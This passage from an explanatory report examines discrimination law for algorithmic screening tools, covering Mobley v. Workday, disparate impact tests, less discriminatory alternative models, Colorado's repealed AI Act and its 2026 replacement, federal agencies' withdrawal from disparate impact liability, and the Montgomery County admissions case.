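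Lin found the hundred rejections enough to make the claim plausible, but they are weaker as proof. The plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or 7.6 for every 100 applications. If each of Mobley's applications independently had that chance of an offer, 100 rejections in a row would happen about once in 2,700 tries. But the applications were not independent, because they all described the same career, and a résumé that most recruiters find weak would produce the same run of rejections as a biased program.

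### The age collective

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. It covers people aged 40 and over who have applied for jobs through Workday since 24 September 2020 and "were denied employment recommendations". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application without recommending the person, and that either the employer received the result or Workday rejected the person automatically.

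Lin left the parties to negotiate what counts as a recommendation. One Workday feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that a "low" score could count as a denial, but it is less obvious whether a "good" one does.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so hundreds of millions of people could join. Lin replied that allegedly widespread discrimination is no reason to keep people from hearing about a lawsuit. Members also did not have to show that they were qualified, because the relevant injury for a court order to stop the practice is having to compete on unequal terms. A claim for money may require individual proof.

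In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to applicants scored by features from HiredScore, a firm Workday had acquired, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* More than 15,000 people have joined the collective.

### The rulings of 2026

Workday then argued that the federal age law protects employees, but not applicants, from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts elsewhere had concluded. Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive (2026) reported, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* An appeals court could therefore still reject the age claim on this legal question after years of argument about the facts.

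By then three more named plaintiffs had joined, and the suit had added claims of sex discrimination and claims under California's discrimination law. On 22 June 2026 Lin let the California claims proceed even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. She also held that the California law makes Workday liable for its own conduct, so plaintiffs don't first have to show that a customer is liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. The ruling could matter a great deal now that federal agencies are withdrawing from disparate impact. The EEOC had supported Mobley earlier in the case, citing guidance on AI that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

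The June ruling also allowed a claim about proxies for disability to proceed. Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that Workday's tools can infer poor health from medical leave, interruptions in employment and patterns that suggest treatment. Lin had dismissed this claim in March because it did not describe how the tools disadvantaged people with physical disabilities. In June she accepted the added detail because it fell within the changes she had permitted, but she did not find that the tools work this way. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

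Workday says its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even if that is correct, it does not fully answer Hughes, because a model can lower an applicant's score for a career gap without having any information about illness.

### Workday's case against a class action

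In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. It argues that because recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, a court would have to judge job by job whether Workday was an agent. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match and Spotlight, which both measure how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for new openings. According to Workday, two different companies built these features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on. Some customers leave them off. *AI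 Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims* (Marbella, 2026) reports that Baltimore's city government says it uses Workday without the AI screening.

These differences are a problem for the plaintiffs because a combined figure for three unrelated features could hide that only one is biased. Lin wrote in 2025 that nationwide statistics might still show the overall effect, but she was applying a lenient standard and said she would examine the issue more closely later.

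Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people in the age collective. It adds that, in the plaintiffs' own statements, applicants describe the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that did not. This undermines conclusions drawn from individual rejections, but it is weak evidence about how often employers advanced older applicants. If employers using a feature advanced 4% of older applicants and the others advanced 8%, most older applicants would still be rejected or hear nothing from either group.

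Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### Showing an unequal effect

If the case gets that far, the plaintiffs will have to prove disparate impact. According to Lin's 2024 order, the first step is to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice, and show that the practice caused the disparity.

The four-fifths rule is a quick check for disparity. A model fails if the ratio of selection rates is below 0.8. The table applies the rule to three invented screening models.

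| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 800 of 2,000 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Small employer | 3 of 10 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0.75 |
| Light screening by a vendor | 95,000 of 100,000 (95%) | 97,000 of 100,000 (97%) | 0.98 |

The first two models fail the check by the same margin, but at the small employer one more successful Black applicant would bring the ratio to 1. The third model passes easily, but it rejects 5% of Black applicants and 3% of white ones, a difference far too large to be chance with so many applicants. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance, which makes a very large vendor easier to challenge than a small firm if the claimant can get the data.

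Identifying the employment practice at issue can be hard when a model combines hundreds of features. Title VII allows a claimant to treat the whole process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, a rule that fits many machine-learning models. Causation is harder to establish when recruiters see a score and then decide for themselves. The disparity could arise at either stage, so a claimant should, if possible, compare groups both after the software has scored them and after recruiters have chosen.

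### Whether an accurate model is necessary

At the second step, the employer has to show that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) see a serious weakness in this test, because the case law and the EEOC's guidelines allow an employer to justify a practice by showing that it predicts later results at work, and developers build models to predict those results.

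Suppose a firm trains a model to predict supervisors' ratings, and its supervisors rate Black employees lower than white employees who do the same work. The model gives Black applicants lower scores, which predict the ratings accurately because they reproduce the supervisors' prejudice. Barocas and Selbst conclude that Title VII would appear to permit the model, unless someone has a practical way to show that the relationship is spurious.

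In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, Kim (2017) accepts much of this diagnosis. Judges developed the test for exams that claimed to measure ability, so they asked whether the exam was valid and relevant to the job. A developer can build a model without a theory of what makes a good worker, by searching for whatever correlates with the target, perhaps even social media habits. Asking whether the result is statistically related to the job is therefore circular. Kim would ask what the correlation means, particularly whether it reflects a cause that will continue to hold.

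But Kim thinks the statute already reaches further than this test. Title VII forbids employers to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers or applicants in ways that deprive people of opportunities because of race, sex or other protected characteristics. Kim reads this as a direct ban on "classification bias", the use of classification schemes to sort or score workers in ways that worsen inequality along those lines. On that reading, accuracy would not excuse the firm if its ratings reflected prejudice.

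Kim's reading fits the word "classify" well, but the phrase "because of" makes it debatable what the law forbids when nobody intended the result. Lin has analysed Mobley's claims under the conventional test. Kim's approach would also make it harder for employers to defend themselves if their only records are imperfect ratings. A firm that can check its ratings against something supervisors don't control, such as error rates, should have a better defence than one that can't.

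A vendor may find it harder to prove business necessity than Barocas and Selbst expected. The law requires a practice to be job related "for the position in question", and a general screening tool may score people for thousands of positions. Workday says that decisions vary from job to job, which helps it oppose a class action, but that variation could also require it to justify its scores for each kind of job.

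The second step is different for the age claim, the only group claim that Lin has approved so far. Since 2005 the Supreme Court has allowed employers to defend against age claims by pointing to a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving business necessity.

### Looking for a less discriminatory model

Even if a practice is necessary, a Title VII claimant can win at the third step by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This step could matter for machine learning because developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate but make different mistakes.

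The large employer's model in the table advances 1,100 people. If 660 of them would do the job well, a second model might advance 350 Black applicants and 750 white applicants, also including 660 who would do the job well. The ratio of selection rates would rise from 0.75 to 0.93 with no loss in performance. This can happen if the models make errors on different people, for instance because the first uses an unbroken career as a sign of reliability and the second uses a skills test.

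Claimants can rarely find such a model themselves, because they have neither the training data nor the software. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and co-authors, including Kim and Barocas, argue that companies should have a duty to make a reasonable search for one before they use a model in areas covered by civil rights law. That seems fair, since developers usually try many versions anyway. It would also close a gap in the third step, where an employer that never looked for an alternative can say that it never refused one.

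How much a search can achieve depends partly on the existing model's accuracy. Two yes-or-no models can disagree about a person only if one of them is wrong. If each is wrong about 1% of applicants, they can disagree about at most 2%. With two groups of equal size, replacing one model with the other could then change a group's selection rate by at most 4 percentage points.

The invented employer's panel rejected qualified people from one district, and the employer's model matched every label. Any equally accurate model would make the same decisions, so the limit is zero, and the employer could reject a fairer model as less accurate. Biased labels can therefore protect a model at the third step as well as the second.

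Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas examine other limits in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025). A model that looks fairer on past data may not be fairer to new applicants, as Amsterdam found in its welfare trial. They conclude that a purely numerical definition is not enough and that courts will need a standard of reasonableness. They also find mathematical and computational obstacles to searching for the best model, but regard these as weak limits in practice, since a company can still find a better model without finding the best one.

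The law may restrict how companies search for a less discriminatory model. Barocas and Selbst warned that changing a finished model's results to help one group would be legally and politically contentious. Choosing between two models before using either is easier to defend, though a company that bases its choice on race could still face a claim of disparate treatment. A change that helps one group may not help another, so the search has to cover more than the group that complained.

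### Getting the evidence

All three steps require information that applicants don't have. A rejection email rarely mentions a score. Katyal describes a similar problem with Facebook job advertisements in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) alleged that employers had shown some of these advertisements only to men. "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing," the ACLU's lawyer said.

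The records also often lack the characteristic in question. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data do not include it, and gave no opinion on causation. Lin had suggested in 2025 that graduation year could stand in for age. This would misclassify people who graduated late and miss anyone who left the date out, perhaps to avoid age discrimination.

Such errors tend to make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a model advances 30% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones, the groups are equal in size, and estimating age from graduation year misclassifies a random tenth of each group. The measured rates are 31% for older applicants (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40) and 39% for younger ones (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 30). The faulty labels alone shrink the measured gap from 10 points to 8.

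Workday has tested its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see the results. In May 2026 magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the test data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that the plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet that mentioned the testing, but Beeler held that this mention did not waive the privilege. A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias and still withhold the results from people who say the tool harmed them.

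Beeler also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday has no legal right to obtain the data from them on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for it. She did order Workday to produce demographic reports on its own workforce, since it uses the same tools itself. These reports may help show what the company knew, but they can't replace applicants' scores at other companies.

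Another lawsuit challenges the secrecy directly. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which also ranks candidates, alleging that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers its reports on them. That law requires companies to tell people about such reports and correct disputed information. If the claim succeeds, applicants could learn about a score and challenge errors in it without first proving discrimination.

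### The Meta layoffs

Similar problems arise when employers use software to decide whom to dismiss. Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May 2026. In July a group of its workers sued, alleging that the company had chosen whom to lay off partly on the basis of activity-monitoring data and algorithm-assisted performance rankings. They say these measures gave lower scores to people with certain disabilities and to those on approved medical or family leave.

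Suppose software counts a worker's logged activity over 26 weeks. Someone who takes six weeks of medical leave and otherwise works at the usual rate will have a total 23% below that of an equally active colleague. Dividing by weeks worked would remove that difference, but it wouldn't remove a difference caused by a disability that affects how someone uses a keyboard. Nobody has yet established whether Meta calculated its scores by either method.

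In mid-July, Judge William Orrick denied an urgent request to stop Meta from completing the dismissals of the 26 people who had sued. He said the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Reuters' *Meta lawsuit highlights issues on discriminatory AI tools* (2026). He did not decide whether Meta had discriminated.

The Meta workers are also bound by agreements to settle disputes through private arbitration, so they can't bring a class action or put their case to a jury. Arbitration is confidential, and a worker who obtained good evidence about a ranking system might be unable to share it with colleagues ranked by the same software. This obstacle has not stopped Mobley's case, which is against a vendor that never employed him.

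### Accountability inside companies

Katyal argues that governments have been too reluctant to act on algorithmic bias, so some of the pressure will have to come from inside the industry. She proposes codes of conduct, statements of a system's likely impact on people, and better protection for whistleblowers.

Workday's article *Trust by Design* describes an internal advisory board, oversight by the company's directors, and certification under an international standard for managing AI. These measures may well prevent mistakes, but applicants can't learn from certification of a company's procedures how often a particular tool advances Black or older people. They could learn this from a published impact statement if it included selection rates for each group and explained how the company measured them.

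The privilege ruling makes companies less likely to publish such figures. Maatman and colleagues advise them to have lawyers direct their bias testing, so that the results stay protected. That is sound advice for a possible defendant, but it means a company may have to choose between an impact statement that outsiders can check and test results that outsiders can't use in court.

Whistleblowers matter because they can disclose what a company is unwilling to publish. Katyal points to Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for breaking confidentiality agreements when he revealed how Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles. Since 2016, American law has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer when reporting a suspected violation of the law. An engineer who sees a model advance 30% of one group and 40% of another may not know whether the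 difference is a violation, because that depends on the two steps that follow.

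## Colorado's AI Act and the retreat from liability for unequal effects

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have made companies look for bias in a model before it rejected somebody, rather than afterward, as happens in a discrimination lawsuit. It was the first comprehensive AI law in any American state, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). The state repealed it in May 2026, before it took effect, while the federal government was withdrawing from disparate impact liability in general.

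### What the 2024 Act would have required

The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in areas such as jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance and health care. Developers and deployers (the companies using these systems) would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The Act defined this to include unlawful "differential treatment or impact", so a company could have broken the law without meaning to treat anyone differently.

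The Act would have required most deployers to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year, including any known or foreseeable risk of discrimination. Developers would have had to tell deployers what kind of training data they had used and how they had tested for bias. A company that discovered discrimination would have had 90 days to report it to the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the Act.

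These duties might have exposed the problem with the invented employer's model, which rejected qualified people from one district, since an assessment that compared the two groups' acceptance rates would at least have shown the gap. But the Act did not say what the employer then had to do, such as whether it had to reassess applicants from the district. Businesses had some reason to complain that "reasonable care" was vague, although companies that followed the Act's procedures would have had a legal presumption in their favour.

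### Suspension and repeal

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the original version. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that criticised the Act. The order also set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

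On 9 April 2026 xAI, the company that makes the language model Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims. In the main one, about free speech, xAI argued that the Act would force developers to give up objective truth-seeking and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice.

The Justice Department asked to join the case on 24 April, relying on the Equal Protection Clause of the US Constitution, which restricts unequal treatment by state governments. It objected that the Act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact based on traits such as race and sex (Justice Department, 2026). It also objected to an exemption for systems designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

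The objection to the exemption affected one clause, which lawmakers could have deleted. The other objection was much broader, because if a state violates the Constitution by requiring companies to avoid unequal effects, other disparate impact laws may violate it too, including Title VII's employment rules.

No court ruled on that question before the repeal. Weiser agreed not to enforce the Act until the state had finished writing rules or changed the law. A court order of 27 April gave xAI 28 days after either event to renew its request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The legislature passed a replacement on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later.

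### The law that starts in January 2027

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software whose output affects an important decision and plays more than a trivial part in it.

| | 2024 Act (never in force) | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | None |
| Risk programme and impact assessments | Required of most deployers | Not required |
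| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Not required |
| Notice that software is involved | Required | Required |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Required | Within 30 days |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Liability under existing discrimination law | Not divided between companies | Divided by fault |

The explanation must describe the software's role in the decision and how the person can find out the product's name, its developer and the types and sources of personal data used. The person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data, but the law does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". A human reviewer must be trained, look at the original evidence and have the power to change the decision.

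These rights would be useful but limited for a qualified applicant from the rejected district. The applicant would learn that a model had played a part in the decision, which applicants rejected through Workday's platform often can't tell. The right to correct data wouldn't help, because the address on file is accurate. A reviewer who looked at the applicant's qualifications might well reverse the decision. But each of the 150 misjudged people would have to ask for a review, and a reviewer who sees one file at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern of rejections from the district.

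Colorado's new law is clearer than federal law about who pays. In *Mobley*, the judge had to infer from the word "agent" that a software vendor could be liable to job applicants. Under the Colorado law, a developer can expressly be liable under the state's discrimination laws if a deployer used the software as intended and it influenced the unlawful decision. If a court awarded $100,000 and found the vendor 70% at fault and the employer 30%, the vendor would owe $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the vendor went bankrupt, the applicant could collect the vendor's share from the employer only if other Colorado law already allowed that. The law also voids contracts that make one company cover the other's discrimination damages, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse their software.

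The law firm Goodwin argues in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) that this could bring back much of what the legislature removed. Companies that can't shift liability by contract may test their models and keep records to show that they were careful. This is plausible for a large vendor that expects lawsuits but less likely for a company that expects none, and the new law gives nobody a new right to sue. EPIC regrets the loss of the testing requirements and points out that many of the organisations most likely to use such software are exempt. Hospitals, for example, are exempt from most of the law except when they make employment decisions, so the law would do little about the health model that predicted cost.

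Only the attorney general can enforce the duties on notice, explanation and review. Until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the attorney general's department in the first year, assuming the work would need four-tenths of a full-time post.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January and published a draft on 6 October. The accompanying letter said that enforcement would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and asked for at least another year.

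California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They apply only when software replaces human judgement almost entirely, but they often let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

### The federal withdrawal

Between April 2025 and August 2026, the president, the Justice Department, HHS, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against liability for unintended unequal effects or against state laws that impose it. In his April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, arguing that the threat of liability makes businesses consider race and seek racial balance.

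In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which apply to police forces, courts and others that receive its grants. Those regulations had let the department challenge police forecasts or risk scores with unequal racial effects without proof of intent. HHS made the same change for health care in July 2026.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped recognising disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the federal law against discrimination in lending, when a new rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Opponents have sued to overturn the rule. The dispute is partly about wording, because the Act bans discrimination but, unlike Title VII, does not expressly mention unequal effects.

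The December 2025 order on state AI laws also told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter their "truthful outputs". *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported in July that a new federal proposal still named Colorado's Act as a target, even though it had been repealed.

It is hard to say whether a model trained on biased labels is "truthful." The hypothetical model accurately predicted prejudiced supervisors' ratings, but those ratings were wrong about the employees. A law requiring the developer to change that model might make its output more truthful. The order's objection would apply, however, if a law made a developer hide a real difference.

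Federal agencies can change their regulations and drop their own cases, but they can't repeal a statute. Title VII has expressly allowed disparate impact claims in employment since 1991. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act allows them too, a ruling that affects mortgages as well as rentals. Federal laws on age and disability discrimination also cover some unintended effects.

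State law is becoming more important. Illinois forbids employers to use AI that results in unlawful discrimination, and California allows disparate impact claims like those against Workday. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Companies in Colorado remain subject to the state's older discrimination laws, and the new law states that complying with it is no defence. These claims usually depend on someone having enough money, time and evidence to sue.

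### The argument over unequal effects

Critics of disparate impact liability say that it pushes companies to decide by race. The invented large employer, for example, failed the four-fifths rule by advancing 300 of 1,000 Black applicants (30%) and 40% of white ones. Proving that the model is necessary could take years and require expensive experts, while advancing another 20 Black applicants would be enough to pass. Choosing those 20 because they were Black would be illegal, but it would be quicker and cheaper than defending the model.

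New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and then threw out the results because no Black candidate had scored high enough for any of the vacancies. The city said it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that the exam itself was unlawful, and that a racial gap in the scores was not enough. It added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to every group.

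Liability for unequal effects does give employers an incentive to balance their numbers by race, but that doesn't mean the law requires it. An employer can defend a practice that the job requires, and can satisfy the law by using a better test rather than choosing applicants by race. Critics have a stronger point about companies that settle or quietly adjust their numbers because a defence would cost too much.

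Supporters of disparate impact liability reply that intent is the wrong test for a model. The health model underestimated Black patients' needs, which could happen without anyone disliking them. If the law prohibits only intentional discrimination, a company can train a model on records of past exclusion, leave out race and apply the model to everyone.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman gives a moral reason for objecting in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*. She argues that if an action would worsen the effects of an earlier injustice, that counts against it, even if someone else committed the injustice. Injustice can enter data in two ways. It can make the data false, as when heavier policing makes arrests a poor measure of crime. It can also change the facts that accurate data record. Suppose an insurer charges more to people whose partners have beaten them, because they are more likely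 to be injured again. The forecast may be correct, but the higher premium adds to the harm the violence has already done to them.

Hellman's principle gives one reason among others, so it doesn't show that the insurer must always charge everyone the same. Applying it also requires normative judgements about which past events were unjust and how far their effects reach, and people who agree about the data may disagree about them. Liability for unequal effects avoids some of these judgements, because a claimant doesn't have to trace a disparity to its origins. For the same reason, it can also apply to disparities that no injustice caused.

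### A lender that corrects its labels

The same disagreement affects what a company may do after it finds bias. Suppose a lender wants to predict default from its files on 1,000 Black and 1,000 white borrowers. In each group, 100 people stopped paying and 60 fell behind for a month or two but caught up. The lender's staff recorded the late payers who caught up as defaults if they were Black and as paid if they were white. The recorded default rate is therefore 16% for Black borrowers and 10% for white borrowers, although the two groups repaid equally well.

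A model trained on these labels could give Black applicants worse scores through proxies such as address, even without race as a feature. After comparing the two groups, the lender corrects the 60 wrong labels and retrains the model, still without race as a feature. But if the lender can fund only a fixed number of loans, some Black applicants will now get loans that white applicants would have got under the old model.

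On the anti-classification view of equality, it is wrong to treat people differently because of their race, whichever race it is and whatever the motive. A strict supporter would object that the lender reopened certain files because the borrowers were Black. Supporters of the anti-subordination view object instead to practices that keep a disadvantaged group in a lower position. They would allow the lender to correct the labels and would consider keeping the old ones the greater wrong.

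In this case the lender can satisfy almost everyone by counting a loan as a default only after 90 days without payment and applying that rule to all 2,000 files. The rule changes only the 60 wrong labels. The lender used race only to discover the problem, and a ban on that use would also stop it from checking whether its own staff had discriminated.

The two views conflict more sharply if the payment dates are lost. The lender may conclude from old emails that about 60 of the 160 Black borrowers recorded as defaulting had caught up, without knowing which ones. It could then count each default by a Black borrower as 100/160, or 0.625, of a default when fitting the model. The total would be right, but the lender would be weighting identical records differently by race, and borrowers who really had defaulted would benefit too.

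Alice Xiang's *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021) examines this conflict. Most methods for reducing bias use protected characteristics or proxies for them, while American law strongly favors decisions that ignore them. Xiang warns that courts could accept biased models and forbid the methods that would correct them. She suggests that causal evidence could bring the law and the technical methods closer together, because courts already ask whether race caused a person's disadvantage.

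That would help this lender, which can trace the false labels to its own staff. It would help less if the labels were accurate and Black borrowers defaulted more often because past discrimination had left them with smaller savings. Hellman's principle would still apply, but the lender would have no false labels to correct and would have to decide how much of the cost of an older injustice to bear.

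Ignacio Cofone argues in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem* (2019) that the law should focus on the data a model receives. Blocking information about race rarely works, and allowing it can lead to unequal treatment. Cofone therefore recommends altering the data before training, which lets the finished model apply one rule to every applicant.

Cofone's proposal still uses race, but less directly. Somebody has to decide whose data to alter and by how much, and a rejected white applicant could argue that they were denied a loan because of that decision. Pauline Kim replies to this kind of objection in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), arguing that removing an unfair feature of a model is not the same as giving a group preferential treatment. Her argument is convincing when the old labels were false, since nobody has a good claim to an advantage that depended on a false record,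 but it is less convincing when the developer has only assumed that the groups should have equal results.

Specific statutes also restrict how unequal effects can be corrected. Title VII forbids employers to adjust employment test scores by race, which would rule out some repairs that researchers have proposed, such as giving people equal scores for equal ranks within their racial groups. Credit regulations generally prevent lenders from asking about race except on mortgage applications. A lender might therefore have to guess race from names and addresses, and would apply some corrections to the wrong people.

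### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute about four selective public middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. The case could affect how freely public bodies may choose a race-neutral rule because of its racial effects, though it does not involve AI.

Students qualify for the county's admissions lottery through standardised tests, and those from more affluent schools need higher scores. Asian American students are concentrated in those schools, and their share of places fell after the county began to take school poverty into account. ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) reports that a group of parents sued in 2020, alleging that the county designed the policy to admit more Black and Latino students at the expense of Asian Americans. The county calls the policy a "colorblind lottery".

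The parents lost in the lower courts because Asian American students' share of places was still at least as large as their share of applicants. Suppose these students made up 40% of applicants and their share of places fell from 60% to 45%. Under the lower court's test, the policy would not have harmed them as a group, because 45% is more than 40%, even though they would have lost a quarter of the places they had under the old policy. The Supreme Court will decide whether people who challenge a neutral policy as intentional discrimination have to pass the lower court's test.

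Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students*, argues that the lower court's test would allow a government to discriminate on purpose as long as the targeted group stayed above its share of applicants. (Somin's wife represented the parents in a similar Virginia case, which the Supreme Court declined to hear in 2024.) The objection is serious, because it seems odd to excuse officials who adopted a rule to exclude members of a group on the grounds that the group had been doing well. But the test also protects a county that wants to give children from poor schools a better chance and knows that this will change the racial mix.

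A ruling for the parents could let their lawsuit continue, but they would still have to prove what the county intended. A broader opinion might require a government to have a very strong justification whenever it picks a neutral rule partly to change a racial balance. That could discourage a public agency from choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models. A ruling for the county would make that choice safer, at least as long as no group fell below its share of applicants.

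The case can't directly settle whether the lender may correct its labels, because the county did not alter records by race and the Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not a private lender, which has to follow statutes such as the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Court also isn't considering whether Congress or a state may make companies liable for unintended effects, which was the Justice Department's broader objection to Colorado's Act. Its reasoning could still influence later cases on both questions. The Court is due to hear arguments in the coming months.
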